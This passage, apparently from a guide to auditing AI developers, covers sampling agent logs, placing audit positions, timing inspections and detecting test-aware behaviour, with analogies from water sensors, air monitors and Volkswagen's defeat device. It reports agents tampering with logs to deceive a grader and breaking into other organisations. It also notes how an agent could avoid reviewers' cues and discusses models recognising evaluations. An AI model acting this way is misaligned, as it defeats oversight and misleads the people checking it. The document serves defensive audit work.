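A reader going through the example's runs in random order would reach the first unauthorised action after about 5,000 runs on average, or 0.5% of the total. *Hodoscope* (2026) evaluates ways of ordering agents' actions by a similar measure, the fraction that a reviewer inspects before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. To be worth using in the example, an ordering should bring that fraction well below 0.5%.

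Simple cues can guide a targeted search. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at runs that ended in tool errors, runs close to their message limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. An agent that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones is also worth checking, since it may have found a shortcut.

Suppose such a cue picks out 10,000 of the million runs, and these contain 100 of the 200 failures. The failure rate in this group is 1%, so an auditor who recognises every failure needs to read only about 300 of these runs, a fiftieth of the random sample, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this sample provides no evidence about the other 990,000 runs, which contain half of the failures.

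Auditors can combine the two methods if they record how they chose each run. Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, then weighted each transcript by the number it represented. In the example, an auditor might read 300 of the flagged runs and 3,000 of the others. Each failure found would represent about 33 runs if it was flagged and 330 if it was not. The auditor would expect to find three failures among the flagged runs and would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none among the others. With those results, the auditor would estimate about 100 failures in total, half the true number. Finding no failures in the 3,000 unflagged runs would still be consistent with as many as 990 failures among all the unflagged runs, by a rule that the next part explains. The auditor should report this figure with the estimate.

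How to divide the sample depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor who only needs to show that unauthorised actions occur should spend most of the time on flagged runs. An auditor who wants to estimate how often they occur, or to support a clean finding, needs a substantial random sample. Bodkin and colleagues likewise rely on risk cues when failures are rare, but want auditors to choose part of the sample at random so that results are comparable over time.

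### The rule of three

An auditor who reads 15,000 random runs and finds no failures can't conclude that there are none. If the true failure rate is p and the auditor recognises every failure, the chance of finding none in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the auditor would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, and statisticians call this the rule of three.

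Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They took it from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* The rule works for samples above about 30.

For 15,000 runs, the limit is 3/15,000, or 200 per million. This is exactly the failure rate in the example. A developer with 200 unauthorised runs a month would still produce a clean sample of this size one time in 20. The auditor could word the finding like this:

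> We drew 15,000 runs at random from the 1,000,000 agent runs that the developer logged in September and found no unauthorised action. Assuming we would have recognised every unauthorised action in the sample, the upper limit is about 200 affected runs per million logged runs, at 95% confidence. The finding does not cover runs missing from the log.

The condition about recognition affects the limit, which becomes 3/(15,000 × 0.6), or about 333 per million, when s = 0.6. The last sentence is needed because no calculation on a sample can account for runs the developer left off the list, a problem that requires other methods. The finding should also state the month, because a faulty batch in October would not have affected the September sample.

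The method of selection matters just as much. If failures cluster by batch, an auditor who read 15 whole batches and found no failures has a sample of 15 batches. That is too small for the rule of three, so the auditor needs the exact calculation, which gives an upper limit of about 18% of batches containing failures, or 180 of the 1,000.

Mohl and colleagues used the same reasoning to plan their checks. They assumed that people recognise 80% of flaws, and calculated that people would have to read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw to rule out one in 5% or more of a benchmark's transcripts. For scanners, which they assumed recognise only half of flaws, the number was about 120.

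The probability that the rate is below the upper limit depends partly on what the auditor had reason to believe before sampling, so it is not necessarily 95%. Readers can also easily mistake the limit for an estimate of the rate. Suppose a series of incidents leaves an auditor 90% sure that 200 of the runs contain an unauthorised action, and 10% sure that none do. A clean sample of 15,000 lowers the 90% to about 31%, not to 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including this prior information openly. It also warns that a limit chosen for caution can mislead when people use it in later calculations.

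*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several limits together compounds their pessimism. For example, an auditor might check the same 15,000 runs for ten kinds of failure and find none. The rule of three gives a limit of 200 per million for each kind, and adding the ten limits gives 2,000 per million. But because no run had any of the ten failures, the rule also gives a limit of 200 per million for all of them together.

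### Dividing time between different records

Each additional run adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. With s = 1, the first 5,000 runs in the example give a 63% chance. The next 5,000 add 23 percentage points, and the 5,000 after that add between 8 and 9.

This is a reason to spread the work. Suppose the developer has a second set of a million runs from another system, also with 200 failures. Reading 15,000 runs from one system gives a 95% chance of finding its problem and no chance of finding the other system's. Reading 7,500 from each gives about a 78% chance of finding each problem. The chance of finding at least one problem is 95% under either plan, but an auditor who has to report on both systems should prefer the second.

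Choosing between positions is a similar problem, except that different positions can reveal the same failures. Suppose an auditor is looking for six failures, numbered 1 to 6, and can afford two of these three positions:

| Position | Failures it reveals |
|---|---|
| Internal transcripts | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Network logs | 1, 2, 5 |
| Training and test records | 3, 4, 6 |

The best pair of positions here doesn't include the best single position. The network logs and the training and test records together cover all six failures. The obvious approach, which computer scientists call the greedy method, is to take the best single position and then whichever adds the most to it. That method starts with the internal transcripts, which cover four failures, and either of the others then adds one, for a total of five.

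With three positions, an auditor can simply check every pair. With dozens of systems, offices and kinds of record, the number of combinations soon becomes too large, and it helps to know how badly the greedy method can do. The answer depends on a form of diminishing returns called submodularity. Let F(A) be the number of failures that a set of positions A covers. F is submodular if adding a position x to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set B that contains the small one:

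F(A with x) − F(A) ≥ F(B with x) − F(B).

Coverage always has this property, because a new position adds only the failures that the existing positions miss. Network logs add three failures when the auditor has nothing else, but only one when the auditor already has the transcripts.

Let F* be the coverage of the best possible set of k positions. Adding all k of them to the auditor's current positions would close the gap between the current coverage and F*. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so one of them must close at least 1/k of it alone. The greedy method takes the position with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of F* is missing. This is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.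 For two positions the guarantee is 75%, and in the example the method reached five of six, or 83%.

An auditor can try this method on the earlier table of eleven failures and six positions. If the auditor counts only the failures for which a position provides the first evidence, training and test records cover the most, with four. Internal transcripts add three, network and security logs add two, and pre-release model access and staff records add one each. The public interface adds none. These counts weight all failures equally, so an auditor should instead weight each failure by its likelihood and the harm it could cause. Weighted coverage is still submodular, but the guarantee applies only to failures on the list and only if the auditor is right about where each one leaves evidence.

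### Lessons from water networks

Engineers have worked on this problem for sensors that detect contamination in drinking water. In 2006, teams in a competition called the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks had to place a small number of sensors in two simulated networks. In *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008) showed that the benefits of a placement were submodular, and they chose locations with the greedy method. For the larger network, which had 12,527 possible locations, they simulated 3.6 million contaminations, one starting at each location every five minutes over a day.

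The method did much better than its guarantee. With 20 sensors in the larger network, Krause and colleagues showed that it achieved at least 95% of the best possible reduction in contaminated water consumed, and at least 80% of the best possible result for speed of detection. They calculated these minimums afterwards from the gains that the unused locations would have added, and an auditor can do the same for a list of positions.

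Even the best of 100 random sensor placements did worse on speed than the researchers' own. Simple rules of thumb, including putting sensors where the most people live, protected people no better than random placement. An auditor who goes straight to a developer's most popular product follows a rather similar rule.

The aim of the placement affected the results considerably. These are for 20 sensors in the larger network:

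| Aim | Contaminations detected | Reduction in people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the most people | 34% | 83% |
| Detect the most contaminations | 45% | 50% |
| A balance of the two | 42% | 78% |

Most contaminations in the simulation stayed local, while a few spread through much of the network. Sensors that caught those few protected most of the population, even though they missed most events. Judging an audit by the number of failures it detects would likewise favour positions that reveal many small problems over one that reveals a theft of the weights. Krause and colleagues also warn that a small random selection of scenarios, which other teams had used to save computing time, would probably leave out the most dangerous ones. An auditor's list of failures can also leave out the most dangerous ones if it includes only failures that have already happened often.

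Positions also use different amounts of the budget, and the usual adjustment, choosing the greatest benefit per unit of budget, can fail badly. Suppose an auditor has 100 days. One position takes 1 day and is worth 2 points, and another takes 100 days and is worth 100. The first has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves 99 days, too few for the second, so the auditor ends with 2 points instead of 100. In lecture slides on the water problem, Leskovec (2009) gives a simple remedy, which is to choose positions once by benefit per unit of budget and once by benefit alone, then keep the better result. This guarantees half of the usual 63%. A slower method restores the full guarantee.

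Sensors can also fail and auditors can overlook evidence, which changes the value of overlap between positions. In the example with six failures, the best pair covers all six failures once each. If the auditor recognises a failure with probability s at each position that covers it, that pair finds 6s failures on average. Internal transcripts and network logs cover only five failures, but they give the auditor two chances to notice failures 1 and 2. If misses at the two positions are independent, this pair finds 7s − 2s² failures on average. The two pairs are equal at s = 0.5, and the overlapping pair is better below that. Several of the scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested were below that level.

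### When someone knows where the auditor is looking

The chances calculated so far apply to failures that occur without regard to the auditor's plan. Someone who knows the plan and wants to hide a failure can choose one that the auditor will miss. If the auditor holds the transcripts and the network logs, a failure picked at random from the six has a five in six chance of being covered. Someone who knows which records the auditor holds will choose failure 6, which reduces the chance to zero. In the water network, a poisoner with a map of the 20 sensors could choose one of the many contaminations that none of them detects.

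The auditor then has to improve the worst case instead of the average, and because the worst case is not submodular, the greedy method can fail completely. Suppose the auditor can use only two of three sources. The transcripts reveal failure A immediately but never failure B, the network logs reveal B immediately but never A, and a quarterly incident file reveals both after up to three months. To limit the longest possible delay, the greedy method picks the incident file first, because each of the other sources leaves one failure undetected. Whichever source it adds next, one failure can still go unnoticed for three months. The transcripts and the network logs together would have revealed both failures immediately.

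*Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) presents Saturate, an algorithm for this problem. It sets a target for every scenario and looks for a placement that meets them all; performance above a target doesn't count. The placements can work well against both accidents and attacks, and the algorithm allows for sensors that fail.

At an AI developer, a manager might avoid the auditor by moving sensitive work to a system outside the audit, but an AI agent could also try to avoid detection. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their message logs to deceive a grader. A capable agent that learned which cues reviewers look for could avoid producing them, for instance by taking more steps before submitting a stolen answer. Avoiding a random sample is harder if the auditor draws it after the runs have finished, because nobody can predict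 which runs it will include. The auditor can also change positions unpredictably, although deciding how often to visit each one requires game theory.

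## Choosing when to inspect

An auditor with access to the right records can still inspect them at the wrong time. There are five main ways to time an inspection, and most audit programmes can combine several.

| Timing | How it works | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The developer knows the date in advance | Interviews and reviews that staff have to prepare for | The developer can also prepare its conduct |
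| Unannounced | The auditor arrives without notice | Seeing ordinary practice | Staff can react once the auditor is there |
| Random | Chance decides the date | Deterring violations; estimating how common failures are | Long gaps can occur by chance |
| Event-triggered | A release, incident or major change starts the audit | Problems that the change introduces | Somebody has to recognise and report the event |
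| Continuous | Software checks all the time | Settings and activity that change daily | Somebody has to deal with the alerts |

A random schedule can still be public. If a regulator draws its inspection dates by lot in December and then publishes them, everyone can plan around them.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep particle pollution below national limits. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of the monitors ran only one day in six to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days.

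A satellite measured particle levels at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground was running. Across 1,193 sites monitored every sixth day, levels were 1.6% lower on monitored days, while the five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, because weather and working weeks don't follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around sites that took measurements every day. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% before the closure and disappeared afterward.

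The gap ranged from close to zero when recent air had been clean to more than 7% when a county's readings for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. The monitors were therefore least representative when a county was at risk of breaking the rules. After a site closed, pollution rose on what had been its monitoring days and barely changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitoring days without making up for it on other days.

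Local governments seem to have helped. On monitoring days, they were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These plants run at roughly 60% of capacity and can move work to another day, which a coal power station running around the clock can't easily do. An AI developer has even more freedom than the wood plants because it can tighten a filter or postpone a risky test within minutes. An auditor who announces the dates has to consider this possibility, although it doesn't show that any developer has done this for an audit.

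The obvious remedy, secret random dates, was hard to apply because local staff had to collect the monitors' filters and send them to a laboratory, so someone local had to know the date. More frequent monitoring worked better. At sites with measurements one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at sites far from a daily monitor.

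Measuring more often was also fairly cheap. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured one day in six and $41,000 if it measured every day. If each extra day costs the same, measuring one day in three would cost about $25,000, or a fifth more than one day in six. A few more visits may likewise add little to the total cost of an audit once the auditor has negotiated access and learned how the developer's systems work.

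### Unannounced visits to hospitals

Keeping the date secret prevents preparation, but it doesn't stop people from behaving differently during the visit. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without notice every 18 to 36 months. They stay for a week, and AcademyHealth notes that the hospital's employees know they are there.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the inspection week with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to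 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

The inspectors were not checking death rates, and the study found no significant change in patient safety measures such as infections. According to Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers think staff may have been more vigilant in general. The effect faded once the inspectors left.

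An auditor who judges a developer by what happens during a visit may form too favourable an opinion, even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Records from before the visit don't have this problem, because staff can't change how they handled an earlier alert, although they could delete the record of it. It makes sense to secure the existing logs at the start of an unannounced visit, before watching people work.

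### Fishing trips with an observer on board

Fisheries scientists put observers on some fishing trips to estimate how much fish the whole fleet discards, or throws back into the sea. If crews discard 5% of the catch on observed trips and 10% on the others, captains may be fishing differently because someone is watching, which researchers call an observer effect. But the programme may also be sending most of its observers to large offshore boats that always discard less. This is a deployment effect, and it could produce the same two averages even if no captain fished differently when observed.

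In 2009, Benoît and Allard proposed a way to separate the two, which Duarte and Cadrin (2024), in *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data*, explain and test. The method compares consecutive trips by the same boat. Some pairs consist of one observed and one unobserved trip, and others of two unobserved trips. For each pair, the researcher calculates

(landings on one trip − landings on the other) ÷ the boat's average landings on unobserved trips.

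The pairs without an observer show how much landings normally vary from trip to trip. If the pairs with an observer have a clearly different distribution, the observer is probably changing what the crew does. Since each boat is compared only with itself, it doesn't matter much which boats the programme chose.

Duarte and Cadrin simulated a fleet of 100 boats, observed on between 5% and 85% of trips, and added observer effects of known size. A plain comparison of averages estimated the observer effect accurately only when there was no deployment effect. The paired tests worked despite deployment effects and detected smaller changes, but became unreliable when observers covered more than 60% of trips. One likely reason is that unobserved trips become scarce. At 20% coverage, about half of all sequences of three trips have no observer, but at 70% coverage fewer than 3% do.

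Both problems matter in practice. *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings* found that the proportion of landings with observers differed significantly from the proportion the programme's rules should have produced, which is evidence of a deployment effect. In New England, discard estimates count towards fishing quotas, so crews may gain by behaving differently when watched. Observers covered between 14% and 32% of groundfish trips there from 2010 to 2019, and in 2021 the fishery's managers raised the target to 100%, using cameras as well as people. A workshop report by the US National Observer Program adds that some boats have no room for an observer. Placing more observers on other boats can't correct the resulting error, but video might.

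AI auditors can encounter a deployment effect when the developer helps to choose what they examine, as OpenAI did with the training run it assigned to METR. They can look for an observer effect with a version of the paired test, comparing a team's logs from the audit period with its logs from the weeks on either side. If the difference is much larger than the usual difference between weeks, the audit has probably changed the team's behaviour. The comparison requires logs from weeks when the team didn't expect anyone to check them.

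### How often an auditor must inspect to deter violations

Game theorists began studying inspections in the 1960s, for arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field. The simplest model has an inspector who can't check everything and someone who might break the rules if doing so benefits them.

Let g be what the violator gains if nobody catches the violation, and L the loss if the inspector does. The inspector inspects with probability q, and an inspection detects a violation with probability d, so the chance of being caught is qd. On average, violating the rules brings

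(1 − qd) × g − qd × L = g − qd(g + L).

Obeying the rules brings 0. Violation stops paying when the expression above is no greater than 0, which means that

q ≥ g / (d(g + L)).

If a violator gains 1, loses 9 when caught, and faces inspections that detect half of violations, the inspector needs an inspection rate of q = 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%. If inspections detect only a quarter of violations, the required rate rises to 40%. At a detection rate of 10%, the inspector has to inspect every time. Below that, no inspection rate is high enough, so an auditor whose position reveals almost nothing about a violation can't compensate by inspecting more often. A smaller penalty also raises the required rate. If the violator loses only 1 when caught and inspections detect half of violations, the rate has to be 100%, so audits with mild consequences may deter very little.

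In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) applies the model to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare if nobody checks and pays the fine otherwise, so inspections deter fare dodging when the chance of being checked is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, this is one trip in 20. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them, which lowers d. But fines are a poor measure of success, because if inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would buy tickets and there would be no fines to collect. Similarly, a low number of findings from an AI audit can mean good deterrence or poor detection.

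False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish people who obey the rules. If an inspection wrongly accuses an honest party with probability a, at a loss of F to that party, honesty brings −qaF instead of 0. The required rate rises to

q ≥ g / (d(g + L) − aF).

In the example with a 20% rate, the rate would rise to about 29% if the honest party were falsely accused in 30% of inspections and lost 5 each time.

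Inspectors can gain by announcing how often they will inspect while keeping the dates secret. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and commits to a random schedule. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. This condition matters for audit contracts because if a contract allows four visits a year and the fourth takes place in August, the developer knows that nobody will come before January. An auditor can avoid this by deciding at random each week whether to visit, with the same probability every time. The number of visits will then vary from year to year, so the budget has to allow for extra visits.

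The model only covers people who weigh the gain against the risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic chose to have its agents break into other organisations, so a higher inspection rate would not have deterred those incidents in the way it deters fare dodgers. Inspections can still shorten the time that such failures go unnoticed. If the auditor comes at fixed intervals of T, the next visit is on average T/2 away when a failure begins, and each visit that misses it adds another T. The average delay is

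T × (1/d − 1/2),

provided that the failure persists and each visit has an independent chance of detecting it. With quarterly visits and d = 0.5, the delay is 4.5 months. Halving the interval reduces it to 2.25 months, and raising d to 1 reduces it to 1.5.

Stored records reduce the need for frequent visits because an auditor can examine them later, whereas air quality, for example, has to be measured at the time. If a developer keeps its logs for 90 days, an auditor who comes every 90 days can examine the whole period. With longer intervals, some days' logs will be gone before the next visit.

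### Audits of temporary settings

A dispute about Facebook shows how a careful study can measure a system in an unusual state. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some consenting users from Facebook's usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithm. A reader could conclude that the algorithm normally limits misinformation.

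Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feeds. Because the experiment had assigned users at random, the difference between the groups was real for those three months, but it didn't show what the algorithm did in an ordinary month, without the emergency measures.

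Models can change just as quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. An assessment that ended on 24 April and another that began in mid-May would both have missed the flattering version.

The company that runs a model may also differ from the one that made it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers generated from the weights that Meta had published. A statistical test detected a difference at 11 of the services. An audit of the published weights may therefore not apply to what customers receive. The difference doesn't prove that a service was less safe, since the provider may, for example, have compressed the model to save money.

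Auditors can ask for a change log, a dated list of changes to the weights, instructions, filters and tools. The log should begin some time before the audit and continue after it, so auditors can see whether the developer added a safeguard just before the tests or removed one just afterwards.

### Release-triggered and periodic audits

Outsiders do most of their testing of AI models around a release. At that point, the developer has a finished model and can still delay its release, and the results reach customers when they are deciding whether to use it. But between releases, a developer may change a filter or give an internal agent new permissions without anything prompting an outsider to check.

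Audits triggered by releases would have missed the unreleased prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. Quarterly audits might have helped, depending on their dates. An auditor visiting on 30 June 2026 would have been in time to find the security team's alert about the agents. On a schedule with visits on 1 May and 1 August, the first would have been too early and the second too late.

A trigger based on security events could have brought in an auditor by late June, or even in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw the agents on the internet. But staff advised in June that the run could continue, so the trigger would have worked only if it didn't depend on them judging the event to be serious. A contract could define the trigger as an observable event, such as any connection from a test environment to the open internet.

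Developers could respond by reporting fewer such events or by describing a new model as a minor update. During periodic visits, the auditor can partly check for this by picking a few weeks at random, searching the security logs for events that should have triggered a notice, and counting how many did.

### Continuous monitoring and expiry dates

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose timing inspections according to how quickly the thing being inspected changes. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, review major changes and serious incidents when they occur, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes quickly, such as a model's behaviour through its API. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and would expire automatically when an important one no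 longer holds.

The examples below show how this could work. The conditions and intervals are illustrative.

| Finding | Expires when | Check between audits |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses requests for help with weapons | The weights, instructions or filters change | Compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the configuration every day |
| Test machines can't reach the internet | The network set-up changes, or a more capable agent starts running there | Try to load an outside page every hour |
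| The monitor catches 80% of planted misconduct | The monitor or the agents it watches change | Plant a few new cases every month |
| The safety team can delay a release | The policy or the decision-makers change, or a year passes | Review the minutes of each release decision |

If the conditions are so strict that any change cancels a finding, a developer that updates its software every day will never have a valid one, and readers will start to ignore the expiry dates. Loose conditions leave findings in force after they have stopped being true. The auditor has to decide which changes could plausibly reverse the conclusion, and can test this by making such a change in a copy of the system.

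Automated checks also produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor asks a model the same 500 dangerous questions every day and compares its refusal rate with the 95% measured at the audit, also on 500 questions. If the auditor investigates every difference large enough to arise by chance only one day in 20, an unchanged model will cause about 18 investigations a year. A threshold of three standard errors, or about four percentage points, reduces that to about one a year. A real drop from 95% to 90% would still have about a 70% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. But a developer that recognised the questions could keep the model's answers to them stable while its other behaviour changed, so the auditor has to replace some of the questions regularly.

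Reading agents' transcripts continuously takes far more work. The 1,000 false alarms a month in the earlier scanning example would occupy two people full time if each alarm took 20 minutes to check. If an auditor buys the software without hiring anyone to check the alerts, they will go unread.

Developers will often want to run the monitoring themselves, because the data are sensitive and the systems are theirs. American air monitoring, which local governments largely run, shows one risk of this. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to stop working when local governments expected bad air. They compared the dates of shutdowns with those of pollution alerts, which local governments base on their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

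An AI auditor can apply the same test to gaps in a developer's logs. Random faults should be about as common during a large training run or a test of hacking ability as at any other time. If the gaps coincide with the riskiest work, the auditor should ask for an explanation and treat those hours as unexamined until the developer provides other evidence of what happened.

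## Testing systems that can tell they are being tested

Unannounced and random inspections only help if the inspected party can't tell that an inspection has begun. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official laboratory emissions test, ran the emission controls properly during it, and cut them back on the road. AI models increasingly recognise tests too, but it is much less clear what they do as a result.

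### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a car model goes on sale in the United States, it has to pass a laboratory emissions test. The car's wheels turn on a set of rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. Using the same sequence every time lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes the test easy to distinguish from ordinary driving.

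The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how clean European diesels sold in America were outside the laboratory. The engineers put a portable instrument in three cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator. The engineers didn't name the cars, but their research centre, CAFEE (2019), did in its slides. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

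| Car | On the rollers | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| VW Passat | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

The Passat also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 g/km on the motorway, or 16 times its laboratory result.

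The laboratory's measurements were accurate. The Passat did emit 0.016 g/km on the rollers, and a better laboratory instrument would have given the same result. But a car that was clean only during the test gave the same laboratory results as one that was always clean, so the engineers had to move the instrument to a place where the two cars' emissions differed.

The engineers also ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. They ran the portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment to compare the readings.

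Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove that anyone cheated. The BMW exceeded the limit on the mountain road, where a long climb may have demanded more of the engine than the laboratory sequence does. The Volkswagens also exceeded it in everyday traffic, which was harder to explain. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars, and California's regulators investigated the cause. On 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the report, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing an illegal defeat device, a feature that weakens emission controls outside the test. The university had received about $69,000 for the project. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes how the university's engineers later used the same combination of road and laboratory tests on five Fiat Chrysler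 diesels.

ICCT (2014) combined road measurements from 15 diesel cars, including the American ones, over 97 trips. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a group working with the European Commission to add road tests to type approval, the permission a car model needs before sale. The European Union later made this change, but it couldn't clean up the cars already sold. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* found suspicious emissions in many diesels that predated the road test. Some used control strategies that the manufacturers had openly described, and that the ICCT considers defeat devices under rulings of the EU's highest court. A road test can show that a car pollutes, but not whether the reason is legal. In the United States, ICCT (2020) still listed unidentified defeat devices among the things that more road data might reveal.

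### How often AI models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Nobody has to program this ability, so an auditor can't look for a piece of code that detects tests, as an engineer could in Volkswagen's emissions software. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. OpenAI found that such reasoning became more common in its o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities.

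Three claims about a model are easy to confuse: that it recognises a test, that it behaves differently as a result, and that the difference hides a failure. All three were true of the Volkswagens. For AI models, the evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second and limited for the third.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They assume that the models answer honestly, which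 nobody has verified.

Developers more often have another AI model search the reasoning text for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition that the tested model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognized the test as a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor with only the reasoning text would have concluded that awareness had dropped by almost four fifths.

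Even that text isn't always available. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured stated awareness in only some of the models it tested, because it often had only summaries of the models' reasoning or no reasoning at all.

A third method is to look for signs of recognition in the model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found a layer in each whose activations separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Across individual questions, the activation measure and the signs of awareness in the answers were only weakly correlated, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer.

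Some of this disagreement may come from the internal methods. Donnelly and colleagues built a research model that puts a special symbol in its answer when it recognises a test, usually without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check three families of internal methods, including ten probes of the kind Heidari and colleagues used, and none could reliably predict when it would appear. The research model relied on fairly obvious clues, so the methods might do even worse on subtler ones.

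Published rates vary widely. The table includes an OpenAI study of November 2026, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), and an academic study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the rates for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, collects the figures for newer Anthropic models.

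| Models | What counts as awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models | The reasoning text mentions a test | 57.0% to 83.7% in a safety test; 4.6% to 23.5% in real use |
| 15 models in the academic study | The reasoning text treats the task as a test | Below 5% in every condition for 11 models |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Stated in the reasoning text, or visible only internally | 0.8% stated; 6.5% only internal |
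| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness connect to a specific choice | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% |

The rows aren't comparable, because they use different tests and different definitions. Under the scoring rules in *Value Leakage* (2026), a model that suspects a user of trying to trick it probably counts as aware, even if it never mentions a benchmark. Detection rates also vary with how much a model reasons. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared three pairs of models, and the versions trained to reason at length detected tests 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points more often. An auditor therefore can't apply a rate from a system card to another test, and needs one measured on the same model taking the auditor's own test.

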